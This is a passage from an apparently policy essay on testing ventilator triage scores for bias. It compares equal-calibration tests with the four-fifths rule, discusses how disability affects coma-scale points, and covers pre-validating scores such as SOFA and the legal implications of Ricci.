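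Legislators would also have to decide what the test compares. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* counts any mathematical model that informs care as a health care algorithm, and it judges bias by comparing patients who receive the same score. The four-fifths rule compares the share of each group that succeeds. A score can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose 60 of 100 patients in group A and 36 of 100 in group B qualify for a ventilator, and patients with the same score die equally often in both groups. The score passes the test in *Guiding principles* but fails the four-fifths rule, because group B's success rate is 60% of group A's.

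To pass both tests, the hospital would have to give ventilators to some patients in group B who were less likely to survive than patients it refused. Some people would accept that because past injustice may have made group B's patients sicker, and others would not. Outcome testing shows how large the gap is and whether the score is wrong, but legislators would still have to make that choice.

Tests of the score alone would also miss two kinds of fault. Most losses in the New York City simulation came from reassessments, so a test has to run the whole protocol, including the timetable. Patients who have never been able to speak are too few for a test to show how the score treats them, and hospitals may not record the disability in a way researchers can search, so somebody still has to read the coma scale and check how it treats patient C.

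In an emergency, the layered design depends on work done beforehand. Miller and colleagues used hospital records from 2014 and 2015, so a public body could have found SOFA's racial error before 2020. A state could have published the results for several scores, with an instruction to ignore coma points caused by a lasting disability. A hospital facing a surge would then choose one of those scores and start using it the same day.

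Checking a score is harder for a new disease, because nobody has records of it yet. The law could let hospitals use a score provisionally for a few months if they record each patient's score, the decision and the result. Researchers could then check the score on patients who received treatment. Patients in the first wave would still bear the risk of unmeasured errors. The technical duties might also keep hospitals from using a better model until a second or third wave.

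Testing in quiet years has a legal advantage in the United States too. New Haven lost *Ricci* after throwing out the results of a promotion exam that firefighters had already taken. According to the Harvard chapter, the decision leaves employers free to consider fairness between groups while they design a test, before anyone relies on the results. A court might treat a triage score differently. But if a hospital reduces the creatinine points for everyone in a year with no shortage, no patient loses a ventilator already assigned under the old score.
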